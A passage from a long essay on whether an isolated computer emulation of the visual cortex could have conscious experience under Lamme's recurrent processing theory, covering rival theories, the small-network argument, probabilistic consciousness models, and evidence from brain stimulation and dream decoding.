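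Losing these synapses would therefore lower the neuron's average voltage by 10 mV. This is realistic, since the voltage fell by about 8 mV in Timofeev's isolated slabs. To make up for the loss, a rig could send each model neuron 5,000 artificial spikes a second at random times. A constant current could restore the same average voltage, but without the fluctuations that sometimes push a neuron over its firing threshold.

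A real rig would need more careful settings. If the neuron had also lost 500 inhibitory synapses with the same firing rate and strength, the average drive would fall to 5 mV, but the standard deviation would rise to about 0.9 mV. Correlations matter more, since with only the original 1,000 synapses, a correlation of just 0.01 between the spikes of any two inputs would raise the standard deviation to about 2.3 mV while leaving the average at 10 mV.

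The random spikes carry no information about the picture, because the program that generates them has no access to it. They only keep the neurons close enough to their firing thresholds to respond to the picture and to one another.

Noise can't do everything that arousing signals do in a living brain, such as stopping neurons from firing in rapid bursts. But modelers can give simulated neurons the properties that real neurons have during wakefulness. The Blue Brain team adjusted its model until the spontaneous activity was comparable to that of a living animal. So the slow waves seen in isolated tissue need not occur in an emulation.

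Slow oscillations could still appear if the builders chose the wrong settings. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* reports that oscillations of 0.5 to 4 cycles a second emerged in a model of spiking neurons with realistic connections. Researchers would need to check the emulation for such waves before drawing conclusions about its recurrent loops. Even an emulation whose activity resembled that of an awake brain would lack something essential if activity in the brainstem or thalamus is itself part of the basis of experience.

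### V1 by itself

Suppose researchers show the textured square to four different emulations, all with suitable background noise. The simplest contains only V1 and a simulated thalamus, like the original Allen Institute model.

An emulation of V1 alone has some recurrence, because horizontal connections let V1 neurons influence one another. If any such exchange is enough, the emulation meets Lamme's condition.

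But V1 alone would probably perform only some of the functions that Lamme attributes to recurrence. Silvanto (2015), in *Why is "blindsight" blind?*, explains that a V1 axon reaches only about 0.6 degrees across the visual field, and that a signal takes about 100 milliseconds to travel one degree through horizontal connections. A signal would need about 200 milliseconds to get from the edge of a four-degree-wide square to its centre, but V1 neurons in Lamme's monkeys distinguished the inside of the square from the background after about 100 milliseconds. Horizontal connections therefore seem too slow to fill in the middle.

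V1 would also respond more weakly without its neighbours. Silvanto describes experiments in which inactivating V5 weakened responses in the early visual areas from the moment those responses began. The effect was strongest for objects that barely stood out from their background. Builders could turn up the activity of an isolated V1 to compensate, but this wouldn't restore the information that V5 supplies about the wider scene.

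Lamme hasn't specified how much recurrence is enough. Mudrik and colleagues ask whether loops between V1 and V2 would be enough or whether they must extend through the whole visual system, but leave the question open. An emulation of V1 alone would have less recurrence than one with V1-V2 loops, so it is a weak candidate.

### Higher areas in a closed loop

In the second rig, V1 sends signals to models of V2, V4 and the other visual areas, and the signals they send back depend on what V1 has just sent. This rig fits Lamme's description best because it has both the exchange between areas and the means to group the lines into a square.

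Models with many connected areas already exist. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) cites multi-scale work on the macaque visual cortex and a spiking model of the human cortex. But the feedback between areas must also be strong enough to have an effect. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a large spiking model that agreed well with recordings from people only after its builders greatly strengthened the synapses between areas.

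If the model's feedback were too strong, it could make silent V1 neurons fire, and V1 might then respond to squares that weren't there. In the living cortex, feedback mostly adjusts the responses of neurons that are already active and doesn't normally make silent ones fire. Researchers could tune the model's feedback until V1 responded to the square in the same stages as in the monkeys.

The computer's slowness shouldn't matter to a functionalist. At Fugaku's speed, a loop that takes 100 milliseconds in a brain would take about 3.2 seconds. But every other process in the model would slow by the same factor, so the model neurons would still affect one another in the same order and with the same relative timing.

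### Recorded feedback

The third rig has the same areas as the second but no closed loops. Researchers run the second rig with the square and record every signal that its feedback and horizontal connections deliver. They then restart the model from the same state, disconnect these connections and play back the recorded signals at the original times.

To open every loop, the researchers must replace every connection that could carry the effects of a neuron's activity back to it. If they replaced only the feedback to V1, V2 and V4 could still exchange signals, and Lamme no longer thinks feedback has to reach V1 for an experience to occur.

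If they do this exactly, every neuron fires just as it did in the closed-loop run, including the V1 neurons that show extra activity for the inside of the square. The two rigs behave differently only if something changes. Suppose the researchers silence a few V1 neurons soon after the picture appears. In the closed-loop rig, this would change what V4 receives and therefore what it sends back. In the playback rig, V1 would still receive the recorded feedback, and it would receive that same feedback about the square even if the researchers showed it a face.

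Lamme attributes experience to repeated interactions between areas, and the playback rig has none. The closed-loop rig grouped the lines on the first run, and the recording already contains the result. So on the most natural reading, the playback rig doesn't meet the theory's condition.

The neuroscientist Catalin Mitelut (2024) conjectures instead, in *A theory of neural emulators*, that conscious states depend on the pattern of neural activity, whatever causes it. He includes local recurrent processing among the mechanisms that an outside source could activate. On this view, the playback rig would have the same experience as the closed-loop rig, since its neurons go through the same sequence of activity.

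Mitelut's evidence is that electrical stimulation of the brain can make awake patients see things, feel emotions or even want to act. But the stimulation only starts or alters activity in a brain whose own loops are still working. It shows that an experience can have an artificial cause, which Lamme can accept, but not that an experience would remain if an outside source supplied every recurrent signal.

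Rejecting Mitelut's view would commit Lamme to the awkward claim that two rigs could differ in experience even though every neuron in them fired at exactly the same times. This would be strange if experience were just a pattern of firing. A functionalist can accept it more easily, by saying that a signal's role includes what it would have done if the other signals had been different.

The playback rig also shows why recordings of V1 aren't enough to identify recurrence. Lamme notes that slow arousing signals, or parallel pathways that run at different speeds, could produce late changes in V1 that look like effects of feedback, so he relies on experiments in which his group removed the areas that send the feedback.

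### A network that only predicts responses

The fourth system is a network like Wang's digital twin, trained to predict the activity of visual neurons. Even if its predictions are accurate, it may simulate only the neurons' outputs.

The recordings used to train such networks may be too slow to reveal the relevant loops. The MICrONS recordings captured 6 to 10 images of neural activity a second, so each image covered at least 100 milliseconds. In that time, the monkeys' V1 neurons went from first responding to the slants to separating the square from its background. A network trained on these images could predict each neuron's overall response without learning the order of these steps.

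Wang's team also checked whether the model neurons had the same preferences for slant and position as the living ones. The match is impressive, but it doesn't show that the network groups lines into surfaces, because the feedforward sweep is enough to produce these preferences.

The loops in the twin's core aren't copies of those between V1 and V4, and nothing in the network's training required them to organise a scene, though someone might still argue that they meet Lamme's condition. An engineer could also remove the loops without changing the network's predictions, because a recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a one-way network with a separate layer for each step. If Lamme's theory is about actual loops, only the version with loops could meet his condition, even though both versions make the same predictions.

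Lamme's own summary of his theory leaves it unclear whether recurrent loops are required. In a table in the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, he describes the theory as functionalist and adds that the functions it explains "happen to be mediated by recurrent interactions in most brains". This suggests that a feedforward network might have experiences if it organised a scene in the right way. Yet he also says that finding conscious experience in purely feedforward processing would be a big challenge to his theory. If only the function matters, a prediction network that learned to group lines would be a candidate for experience, but if the loops matter too, it would also need the right loops.

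Mitelut is again more generous. He argues that a model trained on enough detailed recordings of brain activity and behaviour could have the experiences of the animal it imitates, even if nobody understood how it worked. He thinks the model would have to capture the causes of the activity to predict it. His claim may become more plausible as recordings improve, but a network can predict responses to familiar films well without capturing all the relevant causes. A better test would be to silence some living neurons and see whether the network predicted what happened next.

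The closed-loop rig is therefore the strongest candidate on Lamme's theory. V1 alone has loops but probably can't complete the square. The other two rigs could match many of a visual cortex's responses without reproducing the exchange of signals between its areas.

### Whether a computer emulation preserves experience

Lamme is a functionalist, so he has no obvious reason to reject premise 3 on the grounds that experience requires living neurons. But functionalism doesn't imply that running a computer program would be enough for experience.

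Mudrik and colleagues distinguish functionalism from computational functionalism, which holds that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. A functionalist could reject the computational version and hold that experience depends on what a system does, but that some of what it does isn't computation. Digesting food is a function, for example, but a computer that calculates every step of digestion hasn't digested anything. Their examples of computational theories include global workspace theory and some higher-order theories, but not Lamme's theory. Premise 3 therefore needs the further assumption that organising a visual scene is more like doing a sum, which a computer can do, than like digesting food.

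This assumption is plausible for grouping, because a model that determines which lines belong to the square really has grouped them. It is less clear whether the assumption holds for experience. Lamme would say that experience requires nothing further, but critics who think that experience is more than organising a scene will not accept this.

#### The objection from integrated information theory

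Integrated information theorists reject functionalism altogether, because they identify experience with the way a system's physical parts affect one another. In the debate published by Mudrik and colleagues, the integrated information theorists give the example of a self-driving car whose computer recognises objects and steers around them. They think the car would have no visual experience, however well it drove.

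An ordinary computer illustrates the objection. When two neurons in the visual cortex exchange signals, two physical cells affect each other. When a computer simulates this, a processor retrieves some numbers, calculates new ones and stores them. The same circuits may update a simulated V1 neuron at one moment and a simulated V4 neuron at the next. So the modelled cortex may be richly connected while the computer's physical parts are connected quite differently.

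*Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (Farisco, Evers and Changeux, 2024) explains that integrated information theory allows consciousness in some neuromorphic computers, whose physical parts are connected like neurons. If researchers built the closed-loop rig from such parts, it might be conscious according to the theory. The playback rig would be a weaker candidate even on this hardware, because disconnecting the loops would change how its parts could affect one another. Integrated information theorists could therefore agree with Lamme that closing the loop matters, while denying that a program on an ordinary computer really closes it.

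A functionalist can reply that the loop in the program is real, because changing V4's state changes what later happens to V1. The computer stores those states in physical memory, so the effect is physical too, even though it passes through shared circuits. Integrated information theorists would say this is the wrong kind of physical effect. Their answer assumes their theory's account of what experience is, so it gives Lamme little reason to change his mind. But anyone who gives their theory some weight should be less confident in premise 3 for emulations on ordinary computers.

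#### The biological objection

Anil Seth suggests that consciousness might exist only in living systems. He thinks the brain perceives by predicting the causes of its sensory signals, and that this process stems from the need to regulate the body and stay alive. An emulated visual cortex has no body to regulate, and its predictions cannot help it survive.

Adding a simulated body wouldn't obviously help. The program could represent falling blood sugar and act to correct it, but the computer wouldn't be in danger. Someone who accepts Seth's suggestion could say that the program reproduced only a description of a living process.

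Seth calls the idea untestable for now. It also doesn't explain why staying alive should matter to separating a square from its background. The need to survive may be why brains evolved to do this, without being part of how the visual cortex does it today. Lamme could accept Seth's account of where perception came from and still hold that the loops are enough for experience.

#### Replacing neurons one at a time

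David Chalmers argues for functionalism with a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace the neurons in a person's visual cortex, one at a time, with chips that respond to signals in exactly the same way. The rest of the brain receives the same signals throughout, so the person goes on describing the same colours and shapes. If the person's visual experience were fading, they would be completely wrong about it while reasoning normally in every other respect. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that the experience would remain.

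The argument gives some support to premise 3, because it suggests that visual experience doesn't depend on what the neurons are made of. But it relies on a person who can judge whether anything has changed, and an isolated emulation can't make such judgements. To apply the argument to an isolated emulation, we would first have to agree that the artificial visual cortex supported experience while connected to the person, and then ask whether the experience would survive disconnection, which is a question about premise 1.

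Integrated information theorists can also resist the argument. They could accept that experience would survive if the chips were physically connected like neurons, but deny that it would survive if a single ordinary computer calculated all the chips' outputs.

#### How detailed the emulation must be

Functionalists also disagree about how closely a model must resemble the brain. Farisco and colleagues discuss the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that functional similarity is a matter of degree, since we can describe what a system does in coarse or fine terms. They also cite the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that complex, integrated functions place tight constraints on the parts that carry them out. So even if experience doesn't require living tissue, it might require a much more detailed model than grouping lines does.

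The shape of neurons could matter. Many neurons in the cortex have two sets of branches. Farisco and colleagues note that feedforward signals mainly reach the lower set, while feedback mainly reaches the upper one. A point neuron has no branches and adds both kinds of signal together, so a network of point neurons could have all the right loops without keeping the two kinds of signal apart.

Giving model neurons branches doesn't solve the problem by itself. Neulite's *Publication* page, from the makers of the program that ran the Fugaku model, states that the model uses perisomatic neurons, in which the electrically active channels are at or near the cell body and the branches are passive. Feedback can travel down these branches to the cell body, but it can't set off the local electrical events that occur in the branches of living neurons.

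Another possible requirement comes from Lamme's suggestion that recurrent processing may selectively activate NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that help connections change with experience. He also lists perceptual learning as a possible function of recurrence. If learning is part of what makes recurrence conscious, a model with fixed connections would lack that part, even if it separated the square from its background perfectly. Its builders could add rules that let the connections change. But if the receptors matter because of what they are made of, no program could include them.

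Experiments can show which details the visual functions require. Researchers could run the closed-loop rig with point neurons, then with branched neurons, and then with connections that change. If all three versions separated the square from its background at the right times and responded the same way to disturbances, Lamme would have little reason to think that only the most detailed version had an experience. He would need to identify another function that the simpler versions failed to perform.

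## How small a recurrent network could be and still count

The closed-loop rig is the strongest candidate for experience on Lamme's theory, but much simpler systems also contain loops. If any exchange of signals between neurons is enough for experience, two model neurons that excite each other would have one. Lamme's critics take this as evidence that recurrence can't be sufficient.

One of the two neurons, A, receives a steady input of 1 from outside, and the other, B, receives signals only from A. At each step, A's activity equals its outside input plus half of B's previous activity, and B's activity equals half of A's previous activity. A starts at 1, rises to 1.25 when the first signal comes back from B, and levels off at about 1.33. If the connections pass on a fraction *w* of the activity instead of half, A levels off at 1/(1 − *w*²).

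This is recurrent processing as Lamme and Roelfsema defined it, because feedback reaches a neuron that has already responded and changes its response. The late rise in A's activity looks a little like the extra activity in V1 when a monkey sees a textured square. But a V1 neuron shows this extra activity only if the lines it responds to belong to the square, whereas A's activity rises whatever causes the input.

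### The small-network argument

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, turned examples like this into a general challenge. They argue that for each of the main models of consciousness, there is a very small network that meets the model's conditions without being conscious. Applied to Lamme, the argument has three steps and a conclusion:

- If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, every recurrent network is conscious.
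- Two neurons with connections in both directions are a recurrent network.
- Two such neurons are not conscious.
- Therefore, recurrence is not sufficient for consciousness.

The first step spells out what "sufficient" means, and the second is true by definition. No experiment supports the third. Herzog and colleagues write that "one would not like to assign consciousness" to the small network, which describes what people are willing to believe. Still, it is reasonable to believe that the network isn't conscious. Lamme also asks us to accept that people see things they deny seeing, but he can support that claim by pointing to the visual cortex grouping a scene into surfaces. Nobody has offered a comparable reason to think that A and B see anything.

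Lamme could avoid the literal argument by adding that loops produce experience only with background activity from the rest of the brain. But if artificial signals can replace that activity, a critic can add a third neuron that keeps A and B active.

Other theories have the same problem. Some researchers identify conscious states with the stable result of a competition between neurons. Herzog and colleagues say seven neurons are enough for that, with three that compete, three that supply their input, and one that controls how closely the two groups must match. Three neurons that fire in step would satisfy a theory based on synchrony. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, extend the argument to global workspace theory, because a tiny network can broadcast information to all its members. They add that any two-stage computer program would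 satisfy the simplest version of higher-order theory. So the argument gives no reason to prefer Dehaene's global workspace theory or Fleming's higher-order theory to Lamme's recurrent processing theory.

Herzog and colleagues consider several features that might explain why brains are conscious and A and B are not, including the number of neurons. But there is no obvious reason why ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, should be any better at producing consciousness than a line of three. Attention doesn't help much either, because a modeller can add it as one extra input from a few more cells. Nor does cognition, since a basic calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2, presumably without experiencing anything.

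Complexity is a more promising requirement. Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure that favours groups of neurons with many internal states and only loose connections to their surroundings. Herzog and colleagues respond with a network of nine neurons in three weakly connected clusters. Each neuron has 2<sup>*p*</sup> possible states, which *p* binary digits can describe. The three neurons in a cluster agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. Agreeing on all *p* digits takes:

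100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2<sup>*p*</sup> = 200 × (1 − 1/2<sup>*p*</sup>) milliseconds

The total is always below 200 milliseconds, so a designer can give a cluster any number of shared states and any score, however high. Living neurons couldn't do this, because the tenth vote would have to finish in about 0.2 milliseconds, less time than a single spike takes. A programmer can ignore this limit in model neurons, so the example is a bigger problem for using complexity to judge emulations than for using it to judge brains.

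Herzog and colleagues think recurrence is probably necessary for consciousness, because the membranes of single neurons lose a signal too quickly to hold it for the several hundred milliseconds that conscious perception seems to take. But they argue that recurrence isn't enough, and that nobody has said what must be added to it.

### Accepting experience in small networks

Lamme could instead accept that A and B have an experience, perhaps an extremely faint one. Proponents of integrated information theory accept that two neurons in a loop are conscious. Doerig and colleagues call this panpsychism, by which they mean that all or most systems in the universe are conscious to some degree.

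Their main objection is that any rule about which small networks are conscious would be arbitrary, because there is no evidence to base it on. Researchers test theories of consciousness on cases where the same person is sometimes conscious of something and sometimes not, such as a picture that a mask hides on half the trials. There are no such cases for two neurons, and an isolated emulation has the same problem because it can't report anything either. Evidence for any rule that separates a visual cortex from A and B has to come from whole brains, where researchers can compare the loops that accompany reported experience with the loops that don't.

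Evidence from whole brains counts against the idea that every loop has an experience. Lamme concedes that some loops continue in deeply unconscious people and that the spinal cord also contains loops. A panpsychist can say that these loops have experiences the person knows nothing about, but then the comparison between conscious and unconscious people would explain little.

If a network of fewer than ten neurons can be conscious, the human brain, which has more than ten billion neurons, may contain billions of conscious subsystems, each with its own experience. Doerig and colleagues call this the large-network argument. Anyone who accepts that such small networks can be conscious has to explain why each of us seems to have a single experience, or deny that we do.

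Herzog and colleagues ask what would happen if someone connected two three-neuron networks, each with its own consciousness. The two consciousnesses might merge or stay separate, as some people think happens in split-brain patients, or new groups of neurons might each become conscious. An emulated visual cortex raises the same question on a larger scale. It has loops within V1, loops between V1 and V4, and loops that run through every visual area, and any of them might be the one that experiences the square. Integrated information theory holds that only the subsystem with the most integrated information is conscious, but the bare claim that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness gives no rule for choosing among the loops.

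### Lamme and the missing ingredient

Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme, in a 2006 paper, as an example of someone who accepts that small networks have a vanishingly small amount of consciousness. By 2018, in *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme was treating the question as open.

Lamme grants most of what his critics say. The difference between feedforward and recurrent processing can exist with only two neurons, connected in both directions, and the difference between local and global recurrence with only three. He adds that a few lines of computer code can model attention, working memory or metacognition (the monitoring of one's own mental states), so theories that rely on these functions face the same problem. Versions of these functions also exist throughout the animal kingdom, and maybe in plants. He asks whether we should accept that so many things are conscious, or look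 for a missing ingredient that would set a lower bound on which beings and devices have experiences.

To be useful, a requirement that excludes implausible cases such as A and B would also have to help explain experience in people. A minimum of a million neurons would exclude both cases, but nothing about the millionth neuron explains why experience should begin there.

Lamme's 2025 summary of his theory, in the table published by Mudrik and colleagues, contains a better candidate. He gives the theory's key computation as perceptual organisation, integration and inference, performed through interactions between units that represent individual features. Inference here means settling on a likely interpretation of incomplete signals, as the visual cortex does when it fills in the undrawn edges of a Kanizsa figure. A and B interact, but neither represents a feature, and their interaction doesn't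 organise a scene.

He also allows that other animals, "up to insects", could share the basic mechanisms of experience, though what an animal experiences would depend on its senses and nervous system. He doesn't say that experience stops at insects. If insects might have experiences, the missing ingredient can't be a cerebral cortex or anything else that only mammals have.

Treating perceptual organisation as the key ingredient of experience makes it harder to say why recurrent loops are needed. Doerig and colleagues imagine surgeons replacing a patient's primary visual cortex with a feedforward network that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. The patient would behave as before and report no difference. Doerig and colleagues call this the unfolding argument, and conclude that no experiment could show the loops to be necessary. Lamme could reply, as Block does about computers,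 that different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. But if experience depends on organising a scene, the feedforward network might do that too, and Lamme would have to explain what the loops add.

### Three possible thresholds

Lamme hasn't committed to a lower bound, but his theory and the objections to it suggest three. Experience might require only some recurrence, recurrence that organises what the system perceives, or recurrence in a system that resembles a brain. The choice matters much more for some systems than for others.

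#### Any recurrence

A and B meet the first threshold, as does everything larger that contains a loop. But this threshold is less precise than it looks, because the distinction between recurrent and feedforward networks can easily blur, as Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) warn. They separate superficial from more profound forms of recurrence. An engineer could rewrite A and B as a one-way chain, as with the loops in the digital twin. Under a threshold based on loops alone, the original pair would be conscious and the chain would not, although neither does anything that resembles seeing.

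#### Recurrence that organises

A and B fail the second threshold, but a network doesn't have to be much larger to pass a crude version of it. Twelve units are enough for a network that responds to a row of five patches, each filled with lines that slant left or right. Each patch has two units, one for each slant, and the unit that matches the lines starts with an activity of 1. Two higher units each add up the activity for one slant across the row, then send inhibition equal to a tenth of that total back to the units that prefer that slant.

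If a slant appears in *n* patches, the activity of each unit responding to it settles at 1/(1 + 0.1*n*). Suppose the middle patch slants right and the other four slant left. The middle unit settles at 0.91 and the others at 0.71. If three of the other patches also slanted right, the middle unit would settle at 0.71, even though the lines in its own patch were the same. Like a V1 neuron in Lamme's monkeys, the unit fires more strongly because of feedback when its lines stand out from their surroundings.

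This network detects rarity but doesn't detect surfaces. If two patches at opposite ends of the row both slanted right, it would boost both without representing whether they belonged together. Lamme could therefore insist on real grouping, including filling in surfaces and completing missing edges. A critic would then look for the smallest network that did this for a very small picture, and it would probably need far fewer units than an insect's brain has neurons. Small models can already reproduce other effects that researchers use to study consciousness. Doerig and colleagues describe a six-neuron network that accounts for the switches in binocular rivalry, and they say plainly that it isn't a model of consciousness.

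So the small-network argument still applies under the second threshold, but its conclusion is easier to accept, because a network that groups lines into surfaces does something that visual experience involves, and A and B do not.

Requiring organisation over longer distances and times would raise the threshold further. Nathan Faivre and Christof Koch hid moving images from people by flashing other images to one eye, then measured how the hidden images affected what people saw next. The brain combined the hidden images into motion over intervals of 100 milliseconds, but not over 400 milliseconds or more. Ming Meng and colleagues found that the visual cortex represented a striped pattern as continuing across a gap only when people consciously saw the pattern. In *Consciousness as Inference in Time*, a commentary on Lamme, the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni also focuses on the spatial scale of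 integration.

These results suggest that conscious vision involves loops that span some distance, but they come from whole brains, so they can't show that the distance itself matters. Distance also can't be enough on its own, since the line of ten billion neurons would be long too.

#### Recurrence in a brain-like system

"Brain-like" could mean that a system copies the cells and connections of some part of a brain, or that it has the main parts of an animal's brain, including those that keep the animal awake and control its behaviour. An emulated piece of cortex run on its own is brain-like in the first sense by definition, but not in the second. An emulated insect brain would be brain-like in the second sense.

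#### Applying the thresholds

Besides A and B, the table includes emulations of a cortical column (a small cylinder of tissue that runs through all the layers of the cortex), of V1, and of the connected visual areas with closed loops between them.

| System | Any recurrence | Recurrence that organises | Copy of part of a brain | Main parts of an animal's brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-neuron loop | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
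| Cortical column | Passes | Probably fails | Passes | Fails |
| V1 | Passes | Passes in part | Passes | Fails |
| Connected visual areas | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The column is the hardest case to judge. In a standard simplified model of cortical circuits, each excitatory neuron excites its close neighbours, and all of them drive an inhibitory neuron that suppresses the whole group. Neurons with matching responses can then strengthen one another while weaker responses die away. A column that worked like this could settle on one slant when its input was ambiguous, which is inference of a sort. But it covers only a small patch of the visual field, so its activity couldn't distinguish a patch inside a large square from one in the background. I don't think that is enough to call its activity the organisation of a scene.

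V1 covers the whole visual field and can mark where the slant changes. It probably can't fill in the square without feedback from other areas, so whether it passes the second threshold depends on whether finding an edge is enough. The connected visual areas can find the edge and fill in the surface, so they pass either way.

Neither version of the brain-like threshold suits Lamme's theory very well. If experience depends on what loops do, it is hard to see why a copied column should count while a network of a different design that organised scenes better should not. Requiring the main parts of an animal's brain would exclude A and B, but those parts include systems for action and control that Lamme considers unnecessary for experience.

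The second threshold fits best with Lamme's 2025 summary. It excludes A and B but not an isolated emulation of the visual areas, so the small-network argument doesn't refute the case for experience in such an emulation. Lamme does, however, have to narrow his central claim in response, from local recurrence in general to local recurrence that organises what the system perceives.

### Assigning probabilities instead of a threshold

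Another approach treats recurrence as evidence of experience without deciding how much is enough. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) do this for AI systems and animals in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*. Their model, developed mainly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, includes 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories to informal views about what kinds of things are conscious.

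The model starts with 206 indicators, such as whether a system contains a representation of itself. Experts estimate the probability that the system has each indicator. The indicators are evidence for 20 broader features, and each stance specifies which features matter and how much. The model calculates a probability of consciousness for each stance, then averages them, giving more weight to the stances that experts find more plausible.

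Shiller and colleagues cite the small-network argument and agree that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every stance. They also note that proponents of recurrent processing theories haven't yet specified necessary and sufficient conditions. So they describe the stances in broad terms and don't treat any single indicator as decisive.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this helps. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent probability that a system is conscious, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks that 90 percent of conscious systems and 30 percent of unconscious ones have loops. Finding a loop triples the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. A and B get the same 25 percent as a complete emulation of the visual areas.

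Suppose they also think that 80 percent of conscious systems and 20 percent of unconscious ones organise what they perceive. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the emulation's odds rise fourfold to 12 to 9, a probability of about 57 percent. The odds for A and B fall to a quarter of what they were, a probability of about 8 percent. The two-neuron loop is therefore a much weaker candidate than the emulation, even though neither has to pass a threshold.

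A stance based only on recurrence would exclude the second piece of evidence, so it would rate A and B the same as the emulation unless the experts judged A and B's loop too slight to count. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that some indicators come in degrees and that experts may apply their own threshold. In that case, the experts' answers would include the lower bound Lamme was looking for without stating it.

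The combined results put systems in a plausible order. They favour consciousness very strongly in humans and strongly in chickens, but count against it in the large language models of 2024 and much more heavily against it in ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities themselves. The invented figures above are an example of why, because they depend entirely on assumptions about how common loops are in unconscious systems.

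Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, also combine evidence with degrees of confidence in different theories. They sort the theories by which level of description is supposed to matter for consciousness: a system's behaviour, its computations, its internal causal structure, its organisation as an organism, or its relationship with its environment. Organising a scene is most naturally classed as a computation, and having loops as part of causal structure. Someone who hasn't decided which level is critical can't say whether the feedforward replacement for a visual cortex would have experiences, however thoroughly they examine it. For current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtain probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they read the evidence and how much confidence they place in each level.

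They check their model on a human and a thermostat to see whether its answers are sensible. Herzog and colleagues had also used a thermostat, as an example of a device that two neurons can model, one for the temperature sensor and one for the heater's switch. The check is reasonable because most people would distrust a method that rated a thermostat as probably conscious. But it assumes that such a simple system has no experience, and a panpsychist who thinks small networks have very faint experiences would reject that assumption.

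## What an isolated visual cortex might experience, and whether that would matter morally

If the argument succeeds, an emulated visual cortex with closed loops between its areas has experiences, but it could not tell us what they are like. People, however, can describe what they see when a surgeon stimulates their visual cortex, or what they saw in a dream, and both kinds of experience depend little on signals from the eyes.

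### What electrical stimulation makes people see

A small electric current in V1 usually makes a person see a phosphene, a spot of light that matches nothing in the world. In *Playing the electric light orchestra* (2015), Cicmil and Krug review decades of such experiments on blind volunteers and neurological patients. One volunteer compared a phosphene to a star in the sky. A few people saw short streaks, and the colours ranged from whitish yellow to vivid reds, blues and greens. The spot appears in the part of the visual field that maps to the stimulated site in V1, and it moves when the person moves their eyes.

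Stimulating higher visual areas often produces nothing that the patient notices. When the patient does notice something, it sometimes matches what the stimulated neurons respond to most strongly. Murphey and colleagues stimulated a colour-sensitive patch of one patient's temporal lobe, and the patient saw a bluish purple. Later recordings from the same electrode showed that the patch responded most strongly to blue-purple. The results for faces are less consistent. Puce and colleagues stimulated face-selective sites, and at two-thirds of them patients either hallucinated faces or briefly could not name familiar ones. But when Murphey's group stimulated the fusiform face area, patients saw a plain phosphene or nothing at all. Cicmil and Krug suggest that higher areas may need more complicated patterns of activity than a single electrode can supply.

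Motion gives the clearest match. In *Illusions of Visual Motion Elicited by Electrical Stimulation of Human MT Complex*, Rauschecker, Dastjerdi and colleagues (2011) tested patients who already had electrodes in their brains for clinical reasons. In two of them, some electrodes lay over V5 and the areas next to it. Stimulation there produced illusory motion in 24 of 26 trials, while stimulation away from this region produced none in more than 100 trials. One patient saw the whole visual field jump to the left. The other saw things in the upper right vibrate, including the corner of the experimenter's face. When he closed his eyes and pictured an object, the imagined object vibrated too.

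In these cases, V5 added motion to something the rest of the visual system had supplied. Neither patient described motion without something moving. This fits the idea that V5 contributes the motion in an experience, but gives little reason to think V5 could produce an experience of pure motion by itself.

V1 may not produce phosphenes by itself either. *fMRI of Retina-Originated Phosphenes Experienced by Patients with Leber Congenital Amaurosis* describes a study in which Meister and colleagues gave 22 healthy people magnetic pulses of the same strength. Only some saw phosphenes. When the researchers later scanned everyone's responses to checkerboards, those who had seen phosphenes showed more activity in areas such as V2 and V3, while the others showed slightly more in V1. This evidence is indirect because the scans didn't record the phosphenes themselves. Still, it is another reason to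 expect less from an emulation of V1 alone than from one that includes higher areas.

If researchers injected current into a few model V1 neurons of the closed-loop rig, the most natural guess is that the rig would experience something like a phosphene. A photograph should produce a much richer experience, because an electrode makes neighbouring neurons fire together whatever their preferences, whereas a picture activates them in an organised pattern that the loops can group into surfaces. *Advances in neuroprostheses* makes a similar point about implants for blind people, which produce phosphenes that remain far from the rich structure of natural vision. So the rig's experience of a photograph might contain coloured surfaces at different depths, and if it were shown a film instead, some of those surfaces might move.

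An isolated visual cortex would probably lack most of what people get from seeing. *Review of brain-computer interface technology in ophthalmology* describes a woman, blind for 16 years, who received an implant with 96 electrodes near the border of V1 and V2. She saw phosphenes from 88 of them, and with training she learned to recognise letters such as I, L and C. According to *Neural Vision Restoration in Ophthalmology*, phosphenes acquire meaning through association, memory and the other senses, and users of two retinal implants built a personal "lexicon of flashes" with the help of touch and hearing. An isolated visual cortex has none of these. It might experience a vertical line of light, but it couldn't recognise the line as the letter I.

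### Dreams and decoders

Dreams show that the visual cortex can produce whole scenes without a picture in front of the eyes. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017), in *Hierarchical Neural Representation of Dreamed Objects Revealed by Brain Decoding*, used recordings from two men who fell asleep in a brain scanner. Researchers woke each man repeatedly until he had described something visual after at least 200 awakenings. Horikawa and Kamitani also used scans of the same men looking at 1,200 pictures from 150 categories while awake to train decoders, programs that learn which patterns of brain activity go with which visual features. The decoders then identified the kinds of object in the men's dreams more often than chance, using brain activity from the nine seconds before an awakening.

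Dreaming therefore seems to reuse some of the patterns of waking vision. In an earlier analysis of the dream recordings, this reuse appeared mainly in the higher visual areas, where decoding was more accurate than in the lower ones. Horikawa and Kamitani (2017) found something similar when people deliberately pictured an object, in *Generic decoding of seen and imagined objects using hierarchical visual features*. So an emulated visual cortex running on background activity instead of photographs might have dreamlike experiences. But a dreamer's brain can draw on memories and emotions, and a visual cortex without them might produce only drifting colours and textures.

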